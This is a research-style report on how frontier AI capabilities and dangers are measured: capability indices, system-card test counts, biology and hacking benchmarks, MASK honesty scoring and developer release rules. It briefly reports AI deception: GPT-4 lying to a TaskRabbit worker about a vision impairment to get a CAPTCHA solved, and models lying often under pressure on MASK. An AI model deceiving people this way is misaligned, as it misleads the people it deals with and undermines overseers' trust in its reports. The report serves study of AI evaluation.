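| P | 160 | 73% | 18% |
| Q | 170 | 88% | 38% |
| R | 190 | 98% | 82% |

For model P on the easier benchmark, *a*(*C* − *D*) is 0.1 × (160 − 150) = 1, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is 0.73. The calculation also works in reverse. If a new model has been tested only on the harder benchmark and scored 38%, its capability must be about 170. Epoch AI can then compare it with a model tested only on the easier benchmark.

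The example also shows the effect of saturation. R scores 10 points higher than Q on the easier test and 44 points higher on the harder one. Near the top of the curve, a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in score, which a few unlucky answers can hide. Old benchmarks still help to place weaker models, so Epoch AI can keep using their results after developers stop reporting them.

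Only the difference between *C* and *D* affects the expected score. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so an index score of 170 is meaningful only relative to other models' scores. It isn't a percentage, and no value marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

The formula assumes that a sufficiently capable model will score close to 100%, which is false for a benchmark with a faulty answer key. If a quarter of the answers are wrong, the best possible score is about 75%, and the fitting process will make the test appear harder or less sensitive than it is. Using many benchmarks reduces the effect of these errors but doesn't eliminate it.

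Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record score of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. They also announced a switch to a Bayesian method, which estimates a range of plausible capabilities for each model, not just a best value. Epoch AI can now calculate how likely one model is to be more capable than another. The method gives Astra a 72% chance of being ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, with which it was level in October, and a 99% chance of being ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, which it then led by three points. A three-point lead is therefore close to conclusive, at least for models that have taken many tests.

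An index gives Epoch AI a different kind of control over measurement because it chooses which tests to include. A developer can leave an unflattering benchmark out of its system card, but it can't stop Epoch AI from including the result in the index. Readers may not notice which tests produced a given score.

### Whether domain scores add anything to general ability

SecureBio uses the same method for its biology index, and Epoch AI has a version for hacking. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on the hacking index. Two closed models released in April, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, had scored 162 and 165, which puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores are based on only a few tests.

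A separate hacking index is useful only if hacking ability differs from general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) at the Center for AI Safety examined whether safety benchmarks measure something different from general ability. They scored each model's general ability with the weighted combination of ordinary benchmarks that captured the most variation between models, then measured how closely each safety benchmark tracked that score. Many tracked it closely, so a developer could present ordinary progress as progress on safety. More capable models also knew more dangerous material, as measured by WMDP, the Center's own test of hazardous knowledge.

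Today's models are far more capable than the ones in that study, but some recent results fit its conclusion. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 169 on the general index and at 171 on the hacking index, so someone who knew only their general scores would have guessed correctly that they were equally good at hacking.

The biology results are less clear. Astra is almost certainly more capable overall than Fable 5.1, but Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, scored slightly higher than Astra on the virology test. Astra's refusals may account for the difference.

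A close correlation across many models can also hide a much weaker one among the newest models. As an invented example, suppose a model's biology score is its general ability plus an independent part specific to biology, which varies between models with a standard deviation of 5 points. If general ability has a standard deviation of 20 points, as it might across several years of models, its correlation with the biology score is 20 / √(20² + 5²), or about 0.97. Among leading models whose general ability has a standard deviation of only 3 points, the correlation is 3 / √(3² + 5²), or about 0.51. Developers face the second situation when they decide whether to release a model.

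Even if general capability scores correlated perfectly with scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, they wouldn't show how high a score would indicate danger. The virology test has an expert baseline because virologists took it, and a general index can't supply that comparison. But once several models have taken both kinds of test, the general score may roughly predict the next model's result on the specialized test. A developer could then devote more time to uplift trials or to attacks in realistic networks, where results are harder to predict.

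The prediction would fail if a developer had deliberately changed the model. When Li and colleagues removed hazardous knowledge from Yi-34B, its score fell sharply on WMDP's biology questions but only slightly on a broad test of general knowledge. A general index would have rated the model almost as highly as before and missed most of the change in risk. It would also miss most of the added risk if somebody gave an ordinary model extra training in virology.

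## Counts of the tests that developers' reports cite

Developers rarely explain how much a test affected a decision, but they name many of the tests they use. Several groups have counted those tests, in system cards or release announcements, to find out how much developers depend on outsiders. The groups counted different things, so their percentages are hard to compare.

### In-house evaluations and the outside layer

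The largest count, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026), covers 519 evaluations in 75 public system cards. It matches each evaluation to an evaluator and the evaluator's funders, and it classes 68% as internal. The remaining 166 or so, roughly two per card, are outside evaluations, and the same outside organisations recur across developers.

"Internal" probably includes tests that outsiders wrote and developers ran, as Anthropic's "in-house" does. If so, the 68% overstates how much developers control measurement.

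Reed, McCaslin and Righetti's smaller study, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), covers the biology and chemistry benchmarks in three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It lists twelve tests or variants of tests, all with an author or co-author from outside the AI developers. SecureBio wrote four, and FutureHouse wrote or supplied the questions for three. The others came from the WMDP team, the consultancy Deloitte, Gryphon Scientific working with OpenAI, and the company Faculty working with Anthropic.

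Both results can be true because, in biology, outsiders wrote the questions and developers mostly ran them. The twelve don't include trials with people or red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model, so outsiders may have had less say in those.

There are few outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues describe a few specialised private groups, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies. Developers also decide when to use them. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), outside evaluation typically happens when a company opts in or pays for it, and either way the company controls the terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's policy 25% on having outsiders replicate its tests, because OpenAI promised to work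 with them only if it judged that a release warranted deeper testing, and then "when available and feasible". The 32% of evaluations that aren't internal therefore partly reflects how often developers allow outside testing.

### Who pays the evaluators

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that funding for outside evaluation comes largely from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The same funders appear across evaluators significantly more often than they would if each evaluator's funders were chosen at random. The paper also found that developers fund some of the organisations that help evaluate them.

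The concentration of funding could affect which dangers have good tests. If a few funders care most about pandemics and hacking, builders will find it easier to pay for tests of those dangers, and developers will have more such tests to choose from. The concentration doesn't show that any funder interfered with a result, and it isn't very surprising in a young field that interests few donors.

Evaluators also have ties to developers beyond grants and fees. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. Epoch AI aims to charge its partners at least as much as industry consultants would, and puts any profit back into its work, mainly its public research. Its diversified investment portfolio includes semiconductor and AI stocks.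 The mapping includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, so the overlap between developers and their evaluators is probably larger than it shows.

### Biology evaluations at eight developers

Epoch AI's June 2025 review of biology testing covered the latest model cards from eight developers. Epoch AI calculated the share of each company's biology evaluations that were benchmarks, which it defined as sets of closed-ended questions that software marks automatically.

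| Model card | Benchmarks | Other biology evaluations | Benchmark share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 1 | 80% |

Google DeepMind and Anthropic used the same number of benchmarks, although Google DeepMind's share in the last column is twice Anthropic's. Anthropic's share is lower because it also reported three red-teaming exercises or uplift trials, two tests with manual grading and one that Epoch AI couldn't classify.

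The shares also depend on small counting choices. Epoch AI treated the four parts of LAB-Bench in Anthropic's card as one benchmark. Counting them separately would raise Anthropic's share to 7 of 13, or 54%. OpenAI's share would rise to 75% if the definition included open-ended questions that software grades.

Of the other five developers, Meta mentioned tests for chemical and biological risks but gave almost no detail. Epoch AI found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run biology evaluations on their models. This is some of the best evidence on whether a public benchmark can lead a company to cover a new risk. WMDP had been free to download for more than a year and takes little work to run, but that wasn't enough to make these four developers publish a result. They may have tested privately.

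Coverage also changed within companies, which an average over 75 cards doesn't show. The card for Claude 3 had several paragraphs on two or three biology evaluations, while the one for Claude 4, about 15 months later, had more than ten pages. OpenAI's coverage shrank for a time, with a shorter biology section for o3 than for o1.

Biology may not be typical of other risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists companies' tests in tables by domain, with page references to their cards. For automated AI research, the entry that matches Anthropic's Claude 4 card has five items. One is the harder part of SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, and another is a data-deduplication task from METR. The other three are internal: two suites of research tasks and a survey about use of the model within the company. Developers have an advantage in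 this domain because their own staff do the work that the tests are meant to represent.

### Benchmarks in release announcements

System cards have a fairly small audience. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines which tests companies show to everybody else. The researchers went through the announcements for 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025 and recorded by hand all 231 benchmarks that the announcements mentioned. They deliberately left out model cards, so the study is about how companies advertise ability.

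Of these benchmarks, 146 (63%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (39%) appeared in only one release. A few were common, such as AIME 2025, a set of problems from a mathematics competition, which appeared in 46.8% of the announcements.

Baack and colleagues measured each benchmark's popularity by multiplying the number of developers using it by the number of releases mentioning it, then taking the square root. They chose this measure so that a company with many releases couldn't dominate the results. In an invented example, a test that nine developers mention in 16 releases scores √(9 × 16) = 12, while a test that one developer mentions in 36 releases scores √(1 × 36) = 6. AIME 2025 ranked first, the science test GPQA Diamond second, and Humanity's Last Exam ninth.

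Companies are writing more of the benchmarks that appear in announcements. Across all 231 benchmarks, 43.9% of authors were affiliated with industry, 39.0% with academia and 10.1% with nonprofits. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3%, 33.0% and 6.8%. Developers fully or partly created 36 of the 231 benchmarks and used them on their own models. OpenAI made ten of the benchmarks it highlighted.

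Even so, 36 of 231 is 16%, far below the 68% of evaluations in system cards that count as internal. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is based on who wrote a test and the second on who carried out an evaluation. There may also be a real difference, because a company needs a test that both companies use to show it has overtaken a competitor, but it can investigate a danger with a test nobody else uses.

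None of the 231 benchmarks tested for safety, bias or potential harm. Many public tests cover these subjects, so the gap must come from developers' choices. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) found that even outside developers' announcements, coverage of bias, privacy, environmental impact and labor practices is uneven.

Builders also have little control over what developers cite their benchmarks to show. LiveCodeBench's builders describe it as a coding test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Others put it under headings such as reasoning or "cost-efficient intelligence". GPQA's builders wrote its questions for research on how people can supervise models that know more than they do, but companies cite the scores as evidence of scientific ability. WMDP's builders designed it partly for removing knowledge from models,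 and companies also cite it for other purposes.

Published criticism didn't stop companies from citing a test either. More than 60% of the mentions of Humanity's Last Exam came after FutureHouse published its audit in July 2025. The benchmark was new that year, so mentions would probably have grown somewhat anyway, and the criticism may have slowed that growth.

The study covers a single year, and only one of its three researchers assigned the benchmarks to categories, although the others reviewed the results. Its finding about safety tests can't be extended to system cards, where companies normally report those tests.

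### What the reports leave out

A citation is more useful if readers can tell how the developer ran the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting biology and chemistry benchmarks, with 28 criteria. The criteria cover what threat a test is relevant to, how its builders wrote and graded it, how the developer drew out the model's ability, how the model and people performed, and how the developer interpreted the result. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, an independent body can see it and vouch for it in the report.

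STREAM is a checklist for grading how tests are reported, so a poor test with full documentation can score well. Twenty-three experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies advised on the checklist.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the three reports from spring 2025. Some criteria are alternatives to each other, such as those for human and automatic marking, so there were 23 to check. At least one report partly met 16 of these for at least one test, and no report met the other seven. For each company's best-documented benchmark, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. The three reports were among the most detailed available, and other companies had published too little for a useful comparison.

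All three companies cited the virology test, but Google DeepMind included margins of error and left out the experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google DeepMind's six results and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison favors the model on virology because the experts took the test in a harder format. Even so, it gives a very different impression from the original chart, which compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models.

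OpenAI's result shows how much a test's format can matter. Its o3 report used a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio later ran both models in its preferred multiple-response format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have seen no progress in virology between the two models. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, and OpenAI had adopted it by the time of GPT-6 Astra. A count of citations would treat the o3 and GPT-6 Astra reports alike, though SecureBio had much more control over the later measurement.

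None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of how the company drew out the model's ability, or the specific results that would have changed the company's conclusion. The last omission matters most for judging influence. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain how they would combine to change its conclusion.

STREAM's authors have an interest in the subject, since two of the eight worked at SecureBio and two at METR, and both organisations' tests appear in developers' cards. The checklist calls for human baselines, which SecureBio's virology test has, and for developers to point out any departure from a benchmark's standard method. These requests are reasonable, but they give test builders, who already write the questions, a way to influence how companies present scores. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti all helped write the standard they were applying.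 They reduced the risk of bias by having two people assess most of the tests independently and by inviting the companies to object, but an outside team might have graded some items differently.

### Recent system cards, by domain

OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra describes ten biology tests. Four are for the company's High level, which concerns help for novices. They include SecureBio's virology questions and the rewritten version of FutureHouse's ProtocolQA. The other six are for the Critical level, at which a model could help an expert develop a new kind of threat or complete the whole process without people. OpenAI is retiring two of these six and has added three. The set it is keeping checks whether a model can predict, for example, how changes to a protein affect its function, or which mutations will arise as viruses and bacterial DNA evolve together.

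No test in that list is about chemistry. OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones, so it gives them priority and uses the biology results as indicators for its combined biological and chemical category. Chemical weapons would therefore appear in a count of domains with a rating but not in a count of domains with their own benchmark results.

OpenAI added more biology tests in November. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the descriptions of two in-house tests, which OpenAI calls exploratory. In Bio-Probe, a model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. The answers come from 21 unpublished results that seven academics shared with OpenAI, so a model can't have seen them in training. In EUREKA-Bench, a model has to invent a method for a prediction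 task in computational biology, and OpenAI grades the method's accuracy and novelty separately.

SecureBio, OpenAI's outside supplier, is also moving towards questions that only an experiment can answer. OpenAI's version has only 21 results. If each result tested one hypothesis and a model predicted half of them correctly, the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points either way.

The same card includes a test by an outside company, Sequitur Research. GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work, changing the DNA of three harmless organisms and recovering from its own mistakes. The simulated lab was advanced and well equipped. OpenAI doesn't yet have a threshold for a worrying result. OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for new threats from a version of the model without safeguards. The experts concluded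 that the model struggled to combine known concepts into new ones.

Private test suites have become more prominent in hacking evaluations. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes three of them. On one, FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor.

The table shows where some of the main tests in recent cards and assessments come from. Google DeepMind's entries date from June 2025, more than a year before most of the others.

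| Domain | Model | Tests | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | ProtocolQA | Open, rewritten by OpenAI |
| Biology | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio's virology questions | Restricted |
| Biology | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Tacit-knowledge set, TroubleshootingBench | In-house, made with outside experts |
| Biology | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Bio-Probe, EUREKA-Bench | In-house |
| Biology | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Simulated laboratory work | From an outside company, Sequitur Research |
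| Biology | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Virology Capabilities Test | Restricted |
| Biology and chemistry | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | WMDP, parts of LAB-Bench | Open |
| Biology | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Early version of the virology test | Restricted |
| Hacking | Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Cybench, CyberGym | Open |
| Hacking | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Irregular's private suite | From an outside company |
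| Hacking | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | FrontierCyber and two other suites | Run by Irregular |
| Manipulation | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Simulated influence campaign | In-house |
| Alignment and monitoring | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Run by outsiders |

Nonprofits' questions are still most visible in biology, where they also seem to be lasting. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (late October 2026) lists eight biology tests, including ProtocolQA and the virology questions but not the tacit-knowledge set that OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific. In hacking, private suites have taken over much of the role of the open university tests. A single percentage for all domains would hide this difference.

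### Why a citation isn't a measure of influence

Some tests in a system card do not affect the model's rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the evaluations used to assess the High and Critical levels of biological ability separately from "additional informational assessments". It makes a similar division for hacking and AI self-improvement. A simple count gives an informational test the same weight as one that helped set the rating.

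Even a test that counts towards a rating may not affect the outcome. GPT-6 Astra scored above OpenAI's threshold on three of the four High-level biology tests. Suppose, for illustration, that a High rating required two such scores. Then dropping any one test would not have changed the rating. If it required three, dropping any one of the three tests above the threshold would have changed it. The card would cite the same four tests in either case. OpenAI's real procedure is less mechanical than either rule, because the company also weighs red-teaming, outside testing and laboratory trials, and accepts that further trials could change its conclusion.

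Developers can also make important decisions before they publish scores. While GPT-6 Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical hacking ability, citing internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments. When it released the model, OpenAI reported a perfect score on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. Those scores are much easier to count than the evidence behind the earlier announcement, but OpenAI didn't mention either test when it explained its decision. It may still have used them, since "internal evaluations" can include other people's benchmarks.

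Counts can also understate a test's influence. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra would be counted once, but it probably mattered more than many tests that companies cite routinely. SecureBio tested an early version with OpenAI's outer filters switched off and found that the model rarely refused SecureBio's benchmark requests about getting past DNA-order screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. The result changed the model's behavior but not its risk rating.

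Developers can also adopt a benchmark builder's method without using the builder's test. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol below that level. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) follows its discussion of self-improvement with a section on the "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index". The name suggests that OpenAI adapted Epoch AI's way of combining benchmark scores. If so, Epoch AI has influenced how OpenAI tracks general progress, and a count of FrontierMath citations would not capture that influence.

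Developers would provide better evidence if they committed in advance to what they would do at particular scores. STREAM calls for something close to this, but none of the three reports from 2025 provided it. Until developers do, the order of events is more informative than the number of citations, because a benchmark can't have put a danger on a company's list if the company was testing for it before the benchmark existed.

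## Case histories: whether the risk domain or the benchmark came first

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card that already covered biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and the risk of a model copying itself and gathering resources. The public tests that developers now cite most often for those dangers didn't exist yet. The Center for AI Safety and its partners released WMDP a year later, Stanford released Cybench in August 2024, and SecureBio published its virology test in April 2025. So these benchmarks can't be why OpenAI covered those dangers. They could still have influenced companies that started later, such as xAI, which published no safety report on a model until August 2025.

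### Four domains and their first tests

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022. Some tested whether the model could help with weapons, and others tested its hacking ability. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether the model could operate on its own. During that work, GPT-4 asked a worker on the TaskRabbit website to solve a CAPTCHA and told the worker it had a vision impairment. OpenAI described this lie in GPT-4's system card, but nobody had measured how often the model would deceive people.

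Other companies and the US government adopted a similar list within months. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House they would test for biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking ability and self-replication, among other things. Anthropic's first safety framework followed in September and OpenAI's in December, and both covered weapons and autonomy.

| Domain | Public benchmark | Released | Months after GPT-4 | In a developer's report by |
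|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | WMDP | March 2024 | 12 | June 2025 (Google DeepMind) |
| Biology | Virology Capabilities Test | April 2025 | 25 | April 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Hacking | Cybench | August 2024 | 17 | Early 2025 (Anthropic) |
| Autonomy | RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks | November 2024 | 20 | June 2025 (Google DeepMind) |
| Deception | MASK | March 2025 | 24 | August 2025 (xAI) |

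Some of these had public predecessors. For example, Meta released a hacking benchmark called CyberSecEval in December 2023, but that was also after GPT-4 and the White House commitments.

In biology and hacking, the existing list of risks seems to have shaped the benchmarks. WMDP pointed to the private tests that companies and governments were already running, and Cybench cited a US executive order.

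Autonomy is stronger evidence of outside influence on the list. The Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 for autonomy before any developer had a safety framework, and the same team then promoted the idea of such frameworks. OpenAI might have covered autonomy anyway, but an outside group was involved from the start. Its influence came through private testing and policy work, more than a year before it released RE-Bench.

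The order is least clear for deception. OpenAI reported GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a public benchmark from 2021 that checks whether models repeat common misconceptions. TruthfulQA is better described as a test of accuracy than of deception, because a model can repeat a misconception that it believes. If it does count as a test of deception, the benchmark came first. Developers were already looking for deception before the MASK benchmark came out. OpenAI had Apollo Research test its o1 model for scheming in 2024, and Google DeepMind added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims its makers didn't intend, to its framework in February 2025.

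Publication dates are an imperfect guide to influence. OpenAI reported o3's score on the virology questions about a week before SecureBio published its paper, so a restricted test can affect developers before the public hears of it. Such early access is unlikely to reverse the order in biology, where the gap is about two years. A bigger limitation is that the dates cover only the first companies to adopt a domain. Later adopters might copy their competitors' lists, respond to regulators, or begin with whichever tests are free.

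### How MASK tells a lie from a mistake

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) comes from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Its 1,000 public scenarios each pressure a model to lie. A false answer could be a mistake rather than a lie, so MASK gets two answers from the model and compares them.

The tester first puts the model in a situation where lying would be useful and records its answer. In a separate conversation without that pressure, the tester asks questions that bring out what the model believes, then checks whether the earlier answer matches that belief. Suppose a prompt casts the model as a tobacco company's spokesperson, and a reporter asks whether smoking causes lung cancer. If the model tells the reporter that smoking is harmless but says it causes lung cancer when asked neutrally, it has lied. If it denies the link both times, it is wrong but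 honest.

The builders tested 30 widely used models, according to their summary *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems*. They were confident that larger models are not more honest, but less sure that larger models are less honest. *The MASK Benchmark*, another of their summaries, describes two ways they tried to improve honesty. Telling a model to always be honest improved honesty by about 12%, and altering its internal activity improved it by about 14% in some cases. Models still lied often after either change.

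The scoring rule can make an uncertain model look honest. A response counts as a lie only if the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. The dishonesty rate is therefore *b* × *c*, where *b* is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and *c* is the share of those on which it contradicts that belief. A model with *b* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.5 has the same 45% rate as one with *b* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.75, although the second lies more often when it has a consistent belief.

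### xAI's first safety report

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a list of risks before it published any test results. It released xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) in February of that year, covering malicious use and loss of control. The draft applied only to models that weren't yet in development, and the company promised an update within three months. In June, Epoch AI could find no information on whether xAI had tested its models for biological risks. Then in July xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. It said that it had evaluated the model internally, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

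The finished framework and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) both date from August 20. The card has results from nine tests that outsiders wrote. Besides MASK, they include WMDP, the virology test, Cybench and BioLP-bench, in which a model has to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol. Two others came from competitors. xAI measured persuasion with an OpenAI game in which one model tries to make another say a codeword, and it measured flattery with a test from Anthropic.

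WMDP had been out for 17 months by then, so pressure from critics and regulators better explains the timing. Journalists had criticized the report's absence in July, and the European Union's obligations for general-purpose models took effect on August 2. xAI had also agreed to sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice.

Outsiders had far more influence on how xAI measured the risks, because they wrote every test of biological, chemical and hacking ability in the card. The available tests may also have limited what xAI measured. The company's framework names radiological and nuclear weapons, but WMDP has no questions about them, and xAI didn't test for ability in either area. Its stated reason, that governments already restrict the information and materials, is sensible, but it would also suit a company with no ready-made test.

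xAI's use of the virology test shows how much freedom the developer still had. It ran only the text questions, which make up 101 of the 322, and compared the results with the experts' 22.1% average on the full test. Grok 4 scored 60% through xAI's programming interface and 71% in the consumer app. SecureBio had measured o3 at 43.8% that spring, and GPT-6 Astra scored only about 56% more than a year later. Grok 4 probably wasn't a better virology adviser than Astra. Easier questions or a different scoring format are more likely explanations, and xAI didn't state which format it used.

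SecureBio experts also helped xAI identify which steps in making a weapon its filters should block, as did experts from RAND, the US standards agency NIST and the Engineering Biology Research Consortium.

### The Center for AI Safety's director and xAI

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI since its launch in July 2023, reportedly for a salary of one dollar and no equity. He also co-authored four of the nine outside tests in the Grok 4 card: MASK, WMDP, the virology test and AgentHarm, which measures whether a model will carry out malicious tasks.

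Hendrycks's connection to xAI isn't needed to explain most of these choices, since other developers also used WMDP and the virology test. It more plausibly explains the choice of MASK, because xAI made that test a condition of release rather than only reporting a score. Hendrycks may have recommended this, or xAI's staff may have chosen MASK themselves. Either way, a benchmark builder had a way to influence xAI that didn't depend on how widely people used the builder's tests.

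### A release rule based on MASK

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test that xAI had developed with SecureBio. And its dishonesty rate on MASK had to be below 1 in 2.

Neither condition limited how capable a model could be. The framework named WMDP, the virology test, BioLP-bench and Cybench but set no threshold for any of them, so a model with a perfect virology score could still have met both conditions. The scores did have some effect, as xAI said it added filters for biological and chemical topics because of Grok 4's strong results in those fields. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a comparison of four developers' safeguards, criticizes xAI for not explaining what the filters were or how well they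 worked.

Grok 4's dishonesty rate was 43%, which met the second condition. However, the system prompt, the text a developer gives a model before any conversation, included an instruction to be honest. The MASK paper found that such instructions help by about 12%. If that means 12 percentage points, and the effect on Grok 4 was the same, its rate without the instruction would have been about 55%, above the limit.

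*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. This is mostly right, because MASK tests whether a model will state a falsehood under pressure in a short exchange, and a model could tell the truth in all 1,000 scenarios yet still pursue hidden aims of its own over a long period. Frequent lying would still make it harder to trust a model's reports about its own work, so a low rate is worth having, and a limit of 50% is hard to defend on either view.

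xAI soon released a model that exceeded even that limit. Its card for the coding model Grok Code Fast 1 dates from August 26, six days after the framework, and the LessWrong post puts the model's dishonesty rate at 71.9%. One possible defense is that honesty under social pressure matters less in a coding tool. But xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) notes that people could also use the model for general chat, and the framework had no exception for coding models.

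An outside benchmark became part of a written release rule, which is about as much formal influence as a test can have, but the rule didn't prevent the release of the first model known to have failed it. The December 2025 version of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* still contains the rule, unchanged, along with the promise to add thresholds for other tests.

### What xAI did in 2026

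xAI dropped the MASK condition the following summer. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since June 30, names no benchmark or numerical threshold. It says only that the company "may utilize" public and internal tests, and that the final decision rests on an overall judgment of the evidence.

The list of risks became more specific in the same document. xAI now has four main domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The company attributes this list to the EU's code of practice, which is unusually direct evidence that a developer's domains came from a regulator. Manipulation wasn't a separate domain in the December version, although xAI had measured persuasion in 2025 and the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) assessed harmful manipulation in April.

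The company kept outside tests in its model cards after removing them from its framework. The table compares the first card with the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) from SpaceXAI, xAI's new trading name. The Grok 4 scores are for the API version.

| Test | Grok 4, August 2025 | Grok 4.6, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 60% (text only) | 67.4% |
| WMDP, biology | 87% | 90.0% |
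| WMDP, chemistry | 83% | 85.3% |
| WMDP, hacking | 79% | 90.1% |
| BioLP-bench | 47% | – |
| LAB-Bench, practical questions | – | 80.7% |
| Cybench | 43% | – |
| CyberGym | – | 79.7% |
| MASK, dishonesty rate | 43% | 1.90% (regraded) |

Most of the change in the last row may come from the grading. SpaceXAI now uses "MASK-Rectified", which doesn't count a response as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and knows it. There is a good argument for this, since a model that says smoking is harmless in the tobacco example may be acting a part, as it would if asked to write a villain's speech. But the reporter in that scenario would still get false information, and a company that deployed such a spokesperson would be deceiving people. Without a score under the original grading, readers can't tell how much more honest the models have become. Under the new grading, Grok 4.6 did slightly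 worse than Grok 4.5, which had a rate of 0.67%.

Outsiders also can't check how SpaceXAI interprets its biology scores, because the framework it cites for its safety thresholds has no numbers. SpaceXAI concluded that Grok 4.6 was below those thresholds for dual-use knowledge and would give limited help to someone with training. Yet the model's virology score of 67.4% is about three times Anthropic's threshold for a notable result and more than twice OpenAI's. Differences in how the companies ran the test might explain part of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. The builders of the virology test largely determined what SpaceXAI measured, but had no say in whether 67.4% was too high.

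SpaceXAI released a newer model on September 21. The announcement, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), promises the company's best-calibrated safeguards so far.

### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, three months before xAI's first card, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had. ASL-3 is meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then use, weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic had introduced these safety levels in its 2023 framework, before either WMDP or the virology test existed.

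Anthropic described the safeguards for Opus 4 as precautionary and provisional. It hadn't concluded that the model had reached that level of danger, but explained that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Under this standard, a model needs the stronger safeguards unless the evidence shows that it is safe enough without them. A low score on a good test can help show this. The safeguards can be justified by a high score that makes the company less sure the model is safe, even if the score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

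Anthropic's evidence included outside tests, such as the virology test and parts of LAB-Bench, as well as results from red-teaming and trials with people. In one trial, participants wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. Anthropic reported that those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who used Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high.

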